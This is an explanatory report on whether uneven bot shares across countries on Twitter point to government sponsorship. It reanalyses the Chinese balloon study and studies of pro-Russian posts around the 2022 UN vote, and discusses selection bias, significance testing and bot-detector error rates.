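# Do uneven numbers of bots across countries show that a government is behind them?

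## What an uneven spread of bots is supposed to show

A social media bot is an account that software runs, wholly or in part. When two countries quarrel in public, researchers often collect posts about the quarrel, use a detection program to estimate which accounts are bots, and assign the accounts to countries. The bot share, which is the fraction of a country's accounts labelled as bots, is usually much higher in some countries than in others. This difference can easily lead people to suspect that a government is behind the bots.

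Ng and Carley (2023), in *Deflating the Chinese balloon*, studied Twitter posts about the Chinese balloon that crossed American airspace early that year. They wrote that the uneven spread of bots across countries gives leads on where the bots come from, "which could be possible signs of state-sponsored bots", but added that they had not investigated state involvement.

The suspicion is a reasonable starting point, since governments do manipulate social media. *The Global Organization of Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (Howard and Bradshaw, 2018) drew on an inventory of 28 countries where government agencies or political parties had done so, including Russia, China, Iran, the United Kingdom and the United States. Contentious subjects also seem to attract bots. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a detector over about 200 million Twitter accounts active around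 seven events. It labelled about 20% of them as bots on average, and 43% around the 2020 US election. They suggest that analysts treat a share above 20% as a hint that bot operators have taken an interest. But anyone with a script and a motive can be an operator, and much of the problem with the inference comes from the terms it uses.

### Bots, inauthentic accounts, influence operations and state sponsorship

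People used the word "bot" loosely long before social media. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) trace its use for programs that index web pages, programs that chat, home computers that criminals have hijacked, and finally automated accounts on Twitter. They point out that the familiar estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic refers to crawlers and scrapers, which do not converse with people. They propose asking separately how a bot is built, what it does and what people use it for. Whether a government is involved is a question about use, whereas bot detectors examine how an account is built and what it does.

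Definitions of bots in the research literature often combine automation with deceit. Some of the definitions that Ng and Carley collected include malice, such as "malicious automated agents". They themselves define a bot neutrally, as an automated account, and note that the same technology can serve good or bad ends. Yet two years earlier, in the balloon study, they had loosely defined bots as fake user profiles. A high bot share in a country means a lot of automation there under the neutral definition, but the loose one treats it as a lot of deceit before anybody has looked for any.

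This report therefore uses "bot" in its neutral sense, to mean an account that a detection method judges to be run wholly or partly by software. The label is an estimate and gives no information about who is behind the account. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it, whether a program or a person does the posting. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) includes in this category accounts for people who do not exist and accounts that hide the real user's age, location or nationality. An influence operation here means an organised effort to sway a public or a debate while hiding its source. An account is state-sponsored if a government body runs, pays for or directs it, either itself or through a contractor.

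None of the four implies another. Five invented accounts show how freely they combine:

| Account | Bot | Inauthentic | Part of an influence operation | State-sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's automatic headline feed | yes | no | no | no |
| A weather ministry's automatic storm warnings | yes | no | no | yes |
| A private citizen arguing under a false identity | no | yes | no | no |
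| A persona that a mining company's hired writers run by hand | no | yes | yes | no |
| An intelligence officer posing as an ordinary voter | no | yes | yes | yes |

A real case close to the first row is @CoronaUpdateBot, one of the accounts that Ng and Carley labelled, which posted public health information during the pandemic. A real case close to the last row is South Korea's 2012 presidential election, in which agents of the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to help the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Court proceedings later made public a list of the accounts, and *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,008 of them. ("Astroturfing" means faking a grassroots movement.) Only a small fraction looked like bots, according to JungHwan Yang, one of the researchers, in the University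 of Illinois' *Evidence of humans, not 'bots,' key to uncovering disinformation campaigns*. Counting bots would therefore have missed most of this documented state operation.

The team that studied South Korea later examined 46 campaigns, nearly all from Twitter's public archive of accounts it had removed. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes automated accounts as only a small part of present-day astroturfing. People who run astroturfing accounts by hand are commonly called trolls. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), a study of the suppression of the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Persian-language Twitter, hypothesizes that citizens and politicians posting under their real names can do the work too. If that is right, a campaign on a government's behalf need not contain any bots or false profiles.

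An influence operation doesn't need a government behind it. Bailey and Howard (2022), in *The Instigators and Targets of Organised Social Media Manipulation*, use the definition that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, applies in its own removals, which covers both governments and non-state actors. Political parties make up a large part of the non-state actors. Howard and Bradshaw found organised manipulation in 16 democracies, and parties took part in 12 of them, usually targeting voters at home around an election or a referendum. A ruling party's campaign office is close to the state but not part of it, and an opposition party's office is plainly separate.

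### The four countries of an account

"Chinese bots" or "American bots" sounds like a plain description. The adjective can refer to any of four places:

- The claimed location is the place the account gives in its own profile.
- The operating location is the place from which somebody actually runs it.
- The target audience is the people whom the account addresses, often in another country.
- The sponsor is whoever pays for or directs the account, and may be in none of the other places.

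Suppose Portugal and Canada are in a dispute over fishing quotas. A ministry in Lisbon pays a freelancer in Nairobi to write posts for an account that poses as a neutral marine biologist in Dublin and urges Canadians to press Ottawa for a compromise. A researcher who sorts accounts by the location in their profiles would count this one as Irish. If the ministry ordered three hundred such accounts, Ireland would appear to have a remarkable number of suspicious accounts for its size, even though nobody there was involved.

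The example is more realistic than it looks. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that the people behind such accounts are often freelancers, usually from developing countries, so the accounts may be run far from their sponsor for ordinary economic reasons. Operators can also claim any location they like. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) compared the US states that likely bots gave in their profiles before the 2016 election with the geography of Twitter conversation in general, and found that the two differed far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). This kind of unevenness could suggest a sponsor in the balloon debate, but the paper calls the profile field trivial to fake and interprets the pattern as part of the bots' disguise. It found no sign that the claimed locations favoured swing states.

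The ranking of countries can change completely depending on which of the four places a dataset records. Bailey and Howard combined the accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for information operations between 2017 and 2021. China was the most common origin, with 31,347 accounts, and Mexico was the most common target, with 5,165 Facebook and Instagram accounts aimed at it. China hardly appeared as a target, probably because few people there can reach those platforms. Meta publishes both the origin and the target of the networks it removes, but Twitter published only the origin, so the target had to be guessed from the language. Neither list is a ranking of governments, because the definition used for both includes non-state actors, and both lists contain only what the companies caught.

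Platforms can also be vague when they link bots to a country. In 2026 X removed a group of accounts that had posted against American data centres and described them as "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, the company gave no further detail about the operators or their ties to China. Readers therefore can't tell whether "Chinese" means that the accounts were run from China, had a Chinese sponsor, or both.

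### How far a government can be involved

Correctly identifying the sponsor's country does not establish what its government did. *State-Sponsored Trolling* (Nyst and Monaco, 2018), a report for the Institute for the Future on online harassment of journalists and critics, divides government responsibility into four overlapping grades.

In the first grade, the state itself carries out the campaign. This grade includes the South Korean agents and the volunteer, amateur or salaried teams that a government funds and instructs. In the second, the government directs a campaign that others carry out. One investigation in Ecuador found that the government had contracted a private company to run a centre for attacking and monitoring the president's critics online. In Venezuela, the communications ministry used channels on Telegram, a messaging service, to tell supporters which messages and hashtags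 to spread. In the third, the government incites attacks without directing them. Diosdado Cabello, a former Venezuelan vice president, used a programme on state television to encourage attacks on an opposition politician. Nyst and Monaco also put the United States in this group, citing the signals that partisan outlets close to President Trump gave to trolls. In the last, a government makes use of a campaign that already exists. China cited online abuse of a French journalist as a reason not to renew her visa.

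Tolerance is a weaker form of government involvement than any of these. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) describes cyberattacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. A government that knows of a troll network on its soil and leaves it alone would be at the "ignore" end.

Nyst and Monaco call the whole range state-sponsored, which suits their purpose of deciding whom to blame. That definition is too wide for judging what a bot count can establish. The narrower sense (run, paid for or directed) covers only the first two grades. Encouragement and tolerance leave almost nothing for a bot detector to find, because supporters who take up a hashtag after a television programme are real people, and from outside they look much like supporters who took it up unprompted.

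### How much an uneven spread should move an opinion

Suppose the accounts are bots and are in the country in question. How strongly their uneven spread points to the government then depends on two probabilities: how likely such a spread is if the government is behind the bots, and how likely it is if the government is not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 100 should change nearly everyone's mind, but a ratio of 1 should change no one's, because the spread is then equally likely whether or not the government is involved.

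Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a certain government is running bots in a certain debate. If it is, the chance that its country will have an unusually high bot share is 80%. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because advertisers, enthusiasts, detection errors and other governments can all produce the same result. In 100 such debates, the government runs bots in 20, and its country has a high bot share in 16 of those. It runs none in the other 80, but its country still has a high bot share in 48 of them. The government is therefore running bots in 16 of the 64 debates where its country has a high bot share, so finding a high share raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to 25%.

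The likelihood ratio does the same sum in one line. It is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. The analyst's starting odds were 1 to 4, and

prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3,

which is odds of 1 to 3, or 25% again. The finding has moved the analyst five percentage points.

Raising the 0.8 to 1, so that a government campaign always produces an uneven spread, only brings the result to 29%. The South Korean case suggests that even 0.8 is generous. The 0.6, which is the chance that innocent causes produce an uneven spread, matters much more. If it were 0.1, the same finding would raise the chance that a government is behind the bots from 20% to 67%. The argument over uneven bot counts is therefore mostly about how often they arise without the government's help, and a study that does not examine this leaves out the more important part of the calculation.

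An even spread would not clear the government either. On the original figures it would lower the chance from 20% to 11%.

Leaked contracts and court testimony are stronger evidence, though they are rare even when a government is guilty, since most operations never come to trial. If the probability of finding such evidence is only 0.1 when the government is involved and 0.001 when it is not, the ratio is 100, which raises the analyst's estimate that the government is involved from 20% to 96%. Weak clues can also add up, because their ratios multiply, but only when the clues are independent. A high share of bot accounts and a high share of bot posts usually come from the same labels on the same accounts, so the second adds little to the first.

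### The links of the inference

To get from an uneven map to a government, an analyst has to establish several things in order:

1. Detection: the accounts labelled as bots are mostly automated, and the method makes mistakes at roughly the same rate in every country under comparison.
2. Location: the country attached to each account is the one the argument needs. A claim about who runs the accounts needs their operating location, and a profile gives only the claimed one.
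3. Comparison: the country's bot share is high against a fair benchmark, such as accounts that discuss the same subject in the same language, and there are enough accounts for the difference to mean something.
4. Exclusion of other causes: commerce, expatriates, unpaid patriots and some other government's disguise do not explain the excess equally well.
5. Positive evidence of a sponsor: something connects the accounts to a government's money, staff, equipment or orders. Only with this does a suspicion become an attribution, a reasoned judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who is responsible. In the South Korean case this link came from court records and the agents' own testimony, and it held without the other four.

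## How bots are counted country by country, and what the counts found

Counting bots by country requires deciding which posts to collect, which accounts to call bots, and which country to assign each account to. The 2023 balloon study is a useful example because it describes these decisions and reports the raw counts.

The United States said the balloon was a Chinese surveillance craft, and China said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023. Ng and Carley wanted to know what kinds of bots had joined the argument and how they behaved, and their findings on where the bots were located were a by-product.

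### The balloon study, step by step

They began by streaming tweets that contained #chineseballoon or #weatherballoon from 31 January to 22 February 2023, and kept only the English ones. The collection came to 1,192,445 tweets from 121,048 accounts. Some of the sample tweets in the paper contain neither hashtag (one has #SpyBalloon and #ChinaSpyBalloon), so the search was probably broader than described. Twitter's streaming service supplied only about 1% of the traffic, and they assume that this sample resembles the rest.

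Next they ran every account through BotHunter, a detection program that Carley had helped to write. It uses an account's text, its profile and the timing of its posts to score how likely the account is to be a bot, from 0 to 1. Ng and Carley counted an account as a bot if it scored 0.70 or more. This cut-off is a convention, and they cite earlier work with cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76. They say researchers should measure how much the choice changes the results. A lower cut-off would raise every country's bot share, but not by the same amount, because countries can differ in how many accounts score in the middle of the scale.

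The researchers assigned each account a country by sending the location in its profile to Nominatim, a free service that matches place names to the map. An account that gave "San Francisco, California" was counted as American, and one that gave "Beijing" as Chinese. All other accounts were grouped as "Rest of the World". The researchers acknowledge that these are claimed locations.

The table shows the result. The last column and the bottom row do not appear in the paper but follow from its counts.

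| Claimed location | Accounts | Bots | Bot share | Fraction of all bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75,036 | 26,439 | 35.24% | 55.4% |
| China | 8,323 | 5,328 | 64.02% | 11.2% |
| Rest of the World | 37,689 | 15,998 | 42.45% | 33.5% |
| All | 121,048 | 47,765 | 39.46% | 100% |

Ng and Carley suggest that China's high share "might reflect the extent and prolific activity of Chinese affiliated accounts" on political issues. Later, in the discussion, they mention possible signs of state-sponsored bots. Right after the disclaimer about state involvement, they add that a good number of the bots may still be state-sponsored, whether American, Chinese or other.

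They take the American figure, though it is the lowest of the three, as an indication that the United States, too, is using digital diplomacy to shape its image. If they read both the highest and the lowest share as signs of a government at work, their argument does not depend on the difference between the shares.

### Redoing the sums

Accounts that claim to be in China are far more likely to be bots than those that claim to be elsewhere, but there are about five American-labelled bots for every Chinese-labelled one. A journalist could therefore take "China has the most bots" or "American bots dominate the balloon debate" from the same table, and both would be accurate in a sense, the first by share and the second by count.

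Outside the Chinese group, 37.6% of the accounts were bots. At that rate, the Chinese group would have had about 3,130 bots instead of 5,328. The excess is therefore about 2,200 accounts, which is less than 5% of the bots in the dataset and few enough for one operator to run.

The paper's average proportion of bots, 47.30%, also needs correcting. It is close to the plain mean of the three regional shares (47.24%), which gives the 8,323 Chinese-labelled accounts as much weight as the 75,036 American-labelled ones. The share for all accounts together is 39.5%. Ng and Carley compare their average with earlier estimates of 5% to 18%. The 39.5% share is still well above those estimates, but by less than their average suggests.

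The paper also divides the bots into News Bots, Bridging Bots (which link separate clusters of accounts) and General Bots (all the rest). It reports that General Bots make up 38.39% of American-labelled accounts, which is impossible because all American-labelled bots together make up only 35.24%. The raw counts give 31.97% for the United States and 38.39% for the rest of the world, so the two percentages were apparently swapped. The number of Chinese-labelled Bridging Bots, printed as 352, should be 16.

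Two other oddities are harder to resolve. The tweet counts for each type of bot imply about 184,000 tweets in total, not 1.19 million. Ng and Carley also say that they set aside accounts with no usable location, but the three regions add up to exactly 121,048 accounts, the number they started with. Perhaps 121,048 was the number left after the removals, or perhaps the accounts without a location ended up in "Rest of the World", in which case that row is not a group of countries. Neither oddity changes the order of the three bot shares.

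### A worldwide count that came out nearly flat

Two years later, the same researchers made a much larger count in *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots* (Ng and Carley, 2025). They start from the observation that people everywhere build bots with the same programming technology. They took about 31 million accounts that had used pandemic hashtags in 2021 and set the cut-off for classifying an account as a bot at 0.5. The bot share was about 20% in nearly every country and had no relation to a country's population or GDP.

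Bot shares clearly depend on the subject and the method as well as the country. The American share rose from about 20% in the pandemic data to 35% in the balloon data, even though the balloon study used the stricter cut-off. The balloon study's figure of 64% for one country is therefore less suspicious than it would be if 20% were normal everywhere.

The inventory's methods section describes each country's percentage as a fraction of all bots, but the figures must be rates within countries, because no more than five countries could each have 20% of the world's bots. One table gives Mexico, Thailand, Norway and Sweden a bot share of exactly 0%, which is hard to believe in a dataset this size, particularly for Thailand, since Thai has the highest bot share of any language in the study. Missing data or a coding fault seems more likely. The text also mentions a higher concentration of bots in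 China and the United States, which contradicts an even spread unless it refers to the number of bots rather than the rate. The finding that bot shares are similar across countries may well be right for most of them, but the table is not reliable enough to establish a normal share for any particular country.

### Pro-Russian posts and the vote at the United Nations

On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to pass a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2023) asked whether bots spreading support for Russia were concentrated in countries that had voted a certain way.

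Researchers collected tweets from February to July 2022 with the hashtags #istandwithrussia, #standwithrussia, #istandwithputin and #standwithputin. Filtering out critics of Russia and Western news outlets left 349,455 messages from 132,131 accounts. The researchers scored the accounts with Botometer, a bot-detection program, and counted those scoring above 0.5 as bots. They located each account by the location tag on its tweets, or by its profile if the tweets had no tag. If neither gave a location, they used the midpoint of its followers' locations. This placed about 70% of the accounts.

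Of the accounts with a score, 20.28% were bots. The share was 20.3% in countries that had abstained, 16.6% in those that had voted in favour and 14.9% in those that had voted against. Geissler and colleagues concluded that abstaining countries such as India and South Africa had been "prime targets" of pro-Russian bots.

The paper reports the rate of bots within each country, including 24.2% for India and 23.9% for the United States. Its methods section defines the rate as the share of a country's classified users that are bots, and its results section states that 24.2% of the accounts in India were bots. These figures could easily be mistaken for shares of all the bots, since those for the four countries listed add up to only 66%.

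For comparison, the researchers also collected posts with the matching pro-Ukrainian hashtags and located a subsample of the accounts:

| Country | Vote | Bot share, pro-Russian posts | Bot share, pro-Ukrainian posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | abstained | 24.2% | 28.57% |
| United States | in favour | 23.9% | 11.42% |
| South Africa | abstained | 10.2% | 16.67% |
| Nigeria | in favour | 7.9% | 0% |

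The pattern by vote is weaker than it looks from the three averages. South Africa abstained, but its bot share in the pro-Russian data is half the average for the whole dataset. The United States voted in favour, and its bot share is level with India's. The abstaining group's average also depends heavily on India. The paper's estimates of how many people in each country posted pro-Russian messages imply about 20,000 Indian accounts, against about 7,500 South African and 5,500 Pakistani ones, so Indian accounts probably made up around half of the group. If they made up exactly half, the other abstaining countries must have averaged 16.4% for the group to reach 20.3%. That is no higher than the 16.6% in countries that voted in favour, so India alone would explain why the abstaining group's average was higher than theirs.

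If a high bot share in India means that Russia was targeting Indians, then the pro-Ukrainian column implies that Ukraine or its supporters were targeting them harder. But that column may rest on too few accounts to count for or against the targeting claim. The paper does not give the size of the subsample, and 28.57% and 16.67% are what two accounts in seven and one in six would produce.

Geissler and colleagues have better evidence than the map. Many of the accounts that Botometer called bots were created around the start of the invasion. On the day of the vote, about 41.7% of the pro-Russian messages came from India. A day later only about 10% did, although the total volume rose from 64,738 to 103,772 messages. A campaign timed to the vote would produce a burst like that, but so would a hashtag that became popular in India for a day, and the timing does not show who was paying.

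The two studies also interpret a high bot share in opposite ways. Ng and Carley treat it as a clue to where the bots come from, which makes China's share a reason to look at China. Geissler and colleagues treat it as a sign of who is being targeted, which makes India's share a reason to look at Russia. Russia voted against the resolution, and the countries that did so had the lowest bot share of any voting group. Each reading can be right in its own case. But if a high share can point either to a country's own government or to another one, an analyst has to know which government to suspect before looking at the shares.

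### Higher than what?

To judge whether a bot share is high, an analyst needs to know what it would have been without a campaign. Ng and Carley compare their regions with estimates that bots make up 5% to 14% of Twitter users, and 14.26% of those in the United States, citing *BotPercent* (2023) by Tan, Feng and colleagues. The main argument in *BotPercent* is that detectors built to judge single accounts are often poorly calibrated for estimating how many bots a whole community has. (A detector is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the accounts it scores at 0.70 are bots.) *BotPercent* therefore combines several detectors and corrects the result. The 35% for the United States in the balloon data comes from a single detector without that correction, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap between 14% and 35%.

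There is no agreed figure for Twitter as a whole either. In 2014 the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that bots made up between 5% and 8.5% of its users. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), by Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, put the figure as high as 15%, and warned that such estimates depend heavily on how a bot is defined and how sophisticated the bots are.

Whether the American figure looks high depends on the benchmark. At 35.24%, it is about two and a half times the *BotPercent* figure, but lower than the figure for the rest of the world in the balloon data. All three regions exceed the 20% level that Ng and Carley suggest as a trigger for closer monitoring.

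A fairer benchmark would apply the same method to other subjects. A researcher could take English-language accounts that claim to be in China, run the same detector with the same cut-off, and see what share are bots when the subject is a football tournament or a new phone. If the share is usually around 60%, the balloon figure is ordinary, but if it is usually 25%, something about the balloon attracted bots and would need explaining. Running the same test on several earlier disputes would show how much the share normally varies between disputes. The balloon study has no comparison of this kind. Geissler and colleagues' pro-Ukrainian data is a step towards one.

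### The wrong people in the denominator

A country's bot share can rise because it has more bots or fewer human users. China blocks Twitter, and most people there don't get around the block with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. The balloon study also kept only tweets in English. The 2,995 human accounts in the Chinese group therefore belong to the few people who got past the block or live elsewhere, write in English and cared about the balloon, along with some people who claimed to be in China as a joke. One such account had a balloon as its profile picture. The group is not a cross-section of Chinese opinion in the way that the 48,597 accounts in the American group might roughly be for the United States.

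The Chinese group contained 5,328 bots. With about 6,800 more human accounts, it would have had about 15,100 accounts in total and the same bot share as the American group, 35.24%. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a block on the platform could easily keep that many people out of an English-language argument. This doesn't show that the block explains the result, but it means the bot share can't be used to distinguish a country with many bots from one with few ordinary users.

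Dividing by all of a country's Twitter users does not solve the problem. When Geissler and colleagues did this to compare support for Russia, they calculated that 2.29% of Nigeria's Twitter users posted pro-Russian messages, compared with 0.263% in South Africa and 0.021% in the United States. Nigeria's rate is based on a count of only 320,000 Twitter users, which may well have been lowered by the government's block on Twitter from June 2021 until January 2022. If the true number was ten times higher, Nigeria's rate would be 0.23%, below South Africa's.

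Missing accounts can also distort the bot share. Botometer returned scores for only 62.5% of the accounts in the pro-Russian data. Geissler and colleagues attribute the gap to Twitter's moderation, so the missing accounts may include many of the worst offenders. If Twitter moderated some countries or languages more strictly than others, bots would be unevenly spread among the remaining accounts for that reason alone. Bots also seem to have been more common among accounts without a location, since the overall bot share of 20.28% is as high as the highest share among the three voting groups.

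### Selection by hashtag and language

All three studies collected accounts through hashtags. This over-represents bots, since Ng and Carley found in their seven-event study that bots use more hashtags than humans do. The size of the effect depends on how ordinary people in each country write, which varies a great deal, so it can change the order of countries as well as inflate their bot shares.

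Suppose 1,000 accounts in each of two countries discuss a dispute, in any language and with or without hashtags, and 200 in each country are bots. The true bot share is 20% in both. A researcher collects only posts with a certain English hashtag, which 80% of the bots in each country use. Half of the 800 humans use it in country A, where people speak English, but only a tenth do in country B, where most people write in their own language.

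| | Bots collected | Humans collected | Observed bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 160 | 400 | 28.6% |
| Country B | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |

Country B appears to have more than twice the bot share of country A, although the two are identical. In general,

observed odds of being a bot = true odds × (fraction of bots that use the hashtag ÷ fraction of humans that use it).

The true odds are 1 to 4 in both countries, but the multiplier is 1.6 in country A and 8 in country B. To correct for the multiplier, a researcher would have to know how often humans in each country use the hashtag, and a collection made with the hashtag cannot contain that information.

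The invented figures were chosen to come out close to the American and Chinese shares in the balloon data. They show that selection could have produced the real gap without any extra bots, but they don't prove that it did.

Hashtags also select by opinion. A tag such as #istandwithputin attracts people who hold a certain view, or pretend to, and the number of real people who hold it differs between India and Britain for reasons unrelated to bots. In the balloon data, #weatherballoon matches Beijing's explanation of what the object was, so it may have drawn in accounts that repeated the explanation and others that mocked it, in proportions that nobody has measured. Geissler and colleagues concede that their English search terms may partly explain why English-speaking countries feature so strongly in their results.

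### Why statistical significance does not help

The difference between the American and Chinese shares is certainly not due to sampling chance. The two shares are more than 50 standard errors apart, where a standard error is the typical amount a share would vary by chance from one sample to another. Researchers usually call a difference significant at about two standard errors.

A significance test, though, only measures how likely a gap this large would be if both groups were random draws from populations with the same bot share. In the hashtag example, the collected populations have different shares, so the test would correctly detect a difference, but we could not infer anything about the two countries from it. Collecting a hundred times as many accounts would leave the observed shares at 28.6% and 66.7% and make the result look more certain, because larger samples reduce random error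 but not bias.

Large samples also make trivial gaps statistically significant. With 10,000 accounts from each of two countries, a bot share of 20% differs significantly from one of 21.1%. With a million accounts each, 20% differs significantly from about 20.1%. Since no two countries use a platform in the same way, almost any pair will differ significantly if the dataset is large enough. The likelihood ratio depends on how often gaps of a given size arise when no government is involved, which a test against "no difference" does not estimate.

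Geissler and colleagues' test also must have treated each account as a separate observation. They compared the three voting groups with an analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and got an F statistic of 84.73 with p < 0.001. The groups differed by only a few percentage points, so a value that high requires tens of thousands of observations. But countries cast the votes at the United Nations, and only 35 abstained. Accounts in one country share a language, a news cycle and often the same trending topics, so thousands of Indian accounts are much closer to one observation about abstaining countries than to thousands. Shared control causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because if one person runs 500 of the accounts, the test counts that person's decision 500 times.

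## Errors in bot detection that differ between countries

Even a fair collection of accounts would give a misleading map if the detector made more mistakes in some countries than in others. Most detectors, including BotHunter and Botometer, learn from accounts that people have already labelled as bots or humans. They first turn each account's text, profile and posting times into numbers called features, such as the account's age, its follower count and how regular the gaps between its posts are. Botometer uses more than 1,000 features, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022).

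Both programs then use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than a month old. Training picks the questions whose answers best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans. The program combines the trees' votes into the account's score.

A score of 0.8 means that the account looks much more like the bots in the training data than like the humans. The chance that it is a bot also depends on how common bots are among the accounts under study, so it may not be 80%. Botometer therefore offers an ordinary score, which assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and a "complete automation probability", which assumes 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular when the aim is to find out how common bots are, because the researcher has to assume a figure first.

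### The choice of cut-off

Published studies use cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76, but not all on the same scale. In the examples in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020), the 0.25 applies to the complete automation probability and the 0.76 to the ordinary score.

In 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil used Botometer to score 521,991 followers of German political parties. At a cut-off of 0.50, 67% counted as bots, and at 0.76, 51.8% did. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had applied the 0.76 cut-off to the parties' followers in 2017 and counted 9.9% as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil saw no reason why the followers should have changed so much in 20 months. A change in Botometer, which has gone through several versions, seems more likely.

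The same cut-off can also be stricter for one country than for another. *A multidisciplinary framework for deconstructing bots' pluripotency in dualistic antagonism* (Xu, Sasahara and colleagues, 2024) compares English and Japanese tweets about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. It uses a cut-off of 0.7 for both, but applies it to the complete automation probability for English and the ordinary score for Japanese. The first is generally more cautious, so English accounts had to look more bot-like to count as bots. About 65% of the English accounts and 78% of the Japanese accounts were classed as bots, and some of that difference may come from using different scales. The English "bots" included the *Kyiv Independent*, a newspaper, and Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister.

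### Accuracy on unfamiliar accounts

In their balloon study, Ng and Carley note that BotHunter was about 98% accurate on the dataset its makers built it with. In their later worldwide inventory, they tested it on three other hand-labelled datasets and got F1 scores of 62.9, 74.1 and 37.4. (F1 combines the fraction of flagged accounts that are bots with the fraction of bots that the detector finds, and 100 is perfect.) Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

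Part of the reason is that high scores on the original data can be easy to get. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports 98% accuracy on one popular dataset from checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The humans in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so all of them had tweeted it. The researchers then trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. On six of the ten, the classifiers scored between 52% and 57%, on a measure where a coin toss would score 50%. They did best on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

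The datasets used to train bot detectors come from a few places and subjects, including a mayoral election in Rome, the 2018 US midterms and Italian retweets. A comparison of countries therefore applies these detectors mostly in places their training data doesn't cover.

The choice of detector can affect the measured share of bots as much as the choice of country. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, ran BotHunter on 27.2 million accounts that had tweeted about the pandemic in spring 2020 and flagged 11.4 million (42%). The inventory used a newer detector on pandemic tweets from 2021 and found about 20%. Different dates and search terms may explain part of this twofold gap, but the gap is larger than the 1.8-fold difference between the Chinese and American shares in the balloon data.

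### Correcting a bot share for known errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978. Applied to bots, it starts from the fact that an observed share contains both the bots that the detector caught and the humans that it mislabelled:

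observed share = detection rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

The detection rate is the fraction of bots that the detector labels as bots, and the false positive rate is the fraction of humans that it labels as bots. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

If the detection rate in the balloon data were 0.85 and the false positive rate 0.15 for both countries, the true bot share would be (0.3524 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 28.9%, for the American-labelled accounts and (0.6402 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 70.0%, for the Chinese-labelled ones. The true gap would then be 41 percentage points, compared with the observed 29. Errors that are equal everywhere always narrow the observed gap, because mislabelled humans add more to the country with fewer bots and missed bots take more away from the country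 with more. Detection errors can therefore exaggerate the gap only if they differ between the countries.

The next table changes only the false positive rate among the Chinese-labelled accounts. Two of the rates come from Gallwitz and Kreil, who found that Botometer flagged 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa in 2019 and 47% of members of the US Congress in 2018.

| False positive rate, Chinese-labelled accounts | True bot share, Chinese-labelled accounts | Gap to the American-labelled 28.9% |
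|---|---|---|
| 15% | 70.0% | 41 points |
| 35.9% (as for dpa staff) | 57.3% | 28 points |
| 47% (as for Congress) | 44.8% | 16 points |
| 55.5% | 28.9% | none |

To create the whole gap, the detector would have to mistake about 55% of the human accounts labelled Chinese for bots, but only 15% of those labelled American. Even if it caught every bot in the Chinese group, it would still have to mistake 49% of the humans in that group for bots. At the dpa rate, the gap would be about as wide as in the raw figures.

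The 0.85 and 0.15 are assumptions, since nobody has measured BotHunter's error rates on the balloon data. Edwards and colleagues point out that the observed share rules out some combinations of error rates. For example, the American false positive rate can't be above 35.24%, or the true share would be negative. They also stress that researchers should estimate the rates separately for each group if they may differ, and should use rates from another study only if they also apply to the new data.

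### False positive rates on accounts checked by hand

Hand checks show whether a false positive rate of 55% is realistic. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser gathered accounts whose status as human or bot was mostly clear: the official accounts of American and German national politicians, self-declared bots, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. In 2019 they collected Botometer scores for 4,134 of these accounts every day for three months.

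Botometer scored a random bot higher than a random American politician 93% of the time, but higher than a random German politician only 77% of the time. A useless detector would do so 50% of the time and a perfect one 100%. Both comparisons used the same bots, so the difference came entirely from how Botometer scored the politicians. The German politicians' scores were also less stable, with 7.4% of them scoring both above and below the 0.76 cut-off during the three months, compared with 0.6% of the American ones.

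Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then calculated what would happen at that cut-off in a population with 15% bots. Overall, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged would be human, and in the German set 76% would be. These are shares of the flagged accounts, whereas a false positive rate is the share of humans who are flagged. In the German set that rate is only about 5% or 6%. The 76% is much higher because Botometer caught only about 10% of the German bots, so the small share of humans it flagged by mistake would outnumber the bots it caught.

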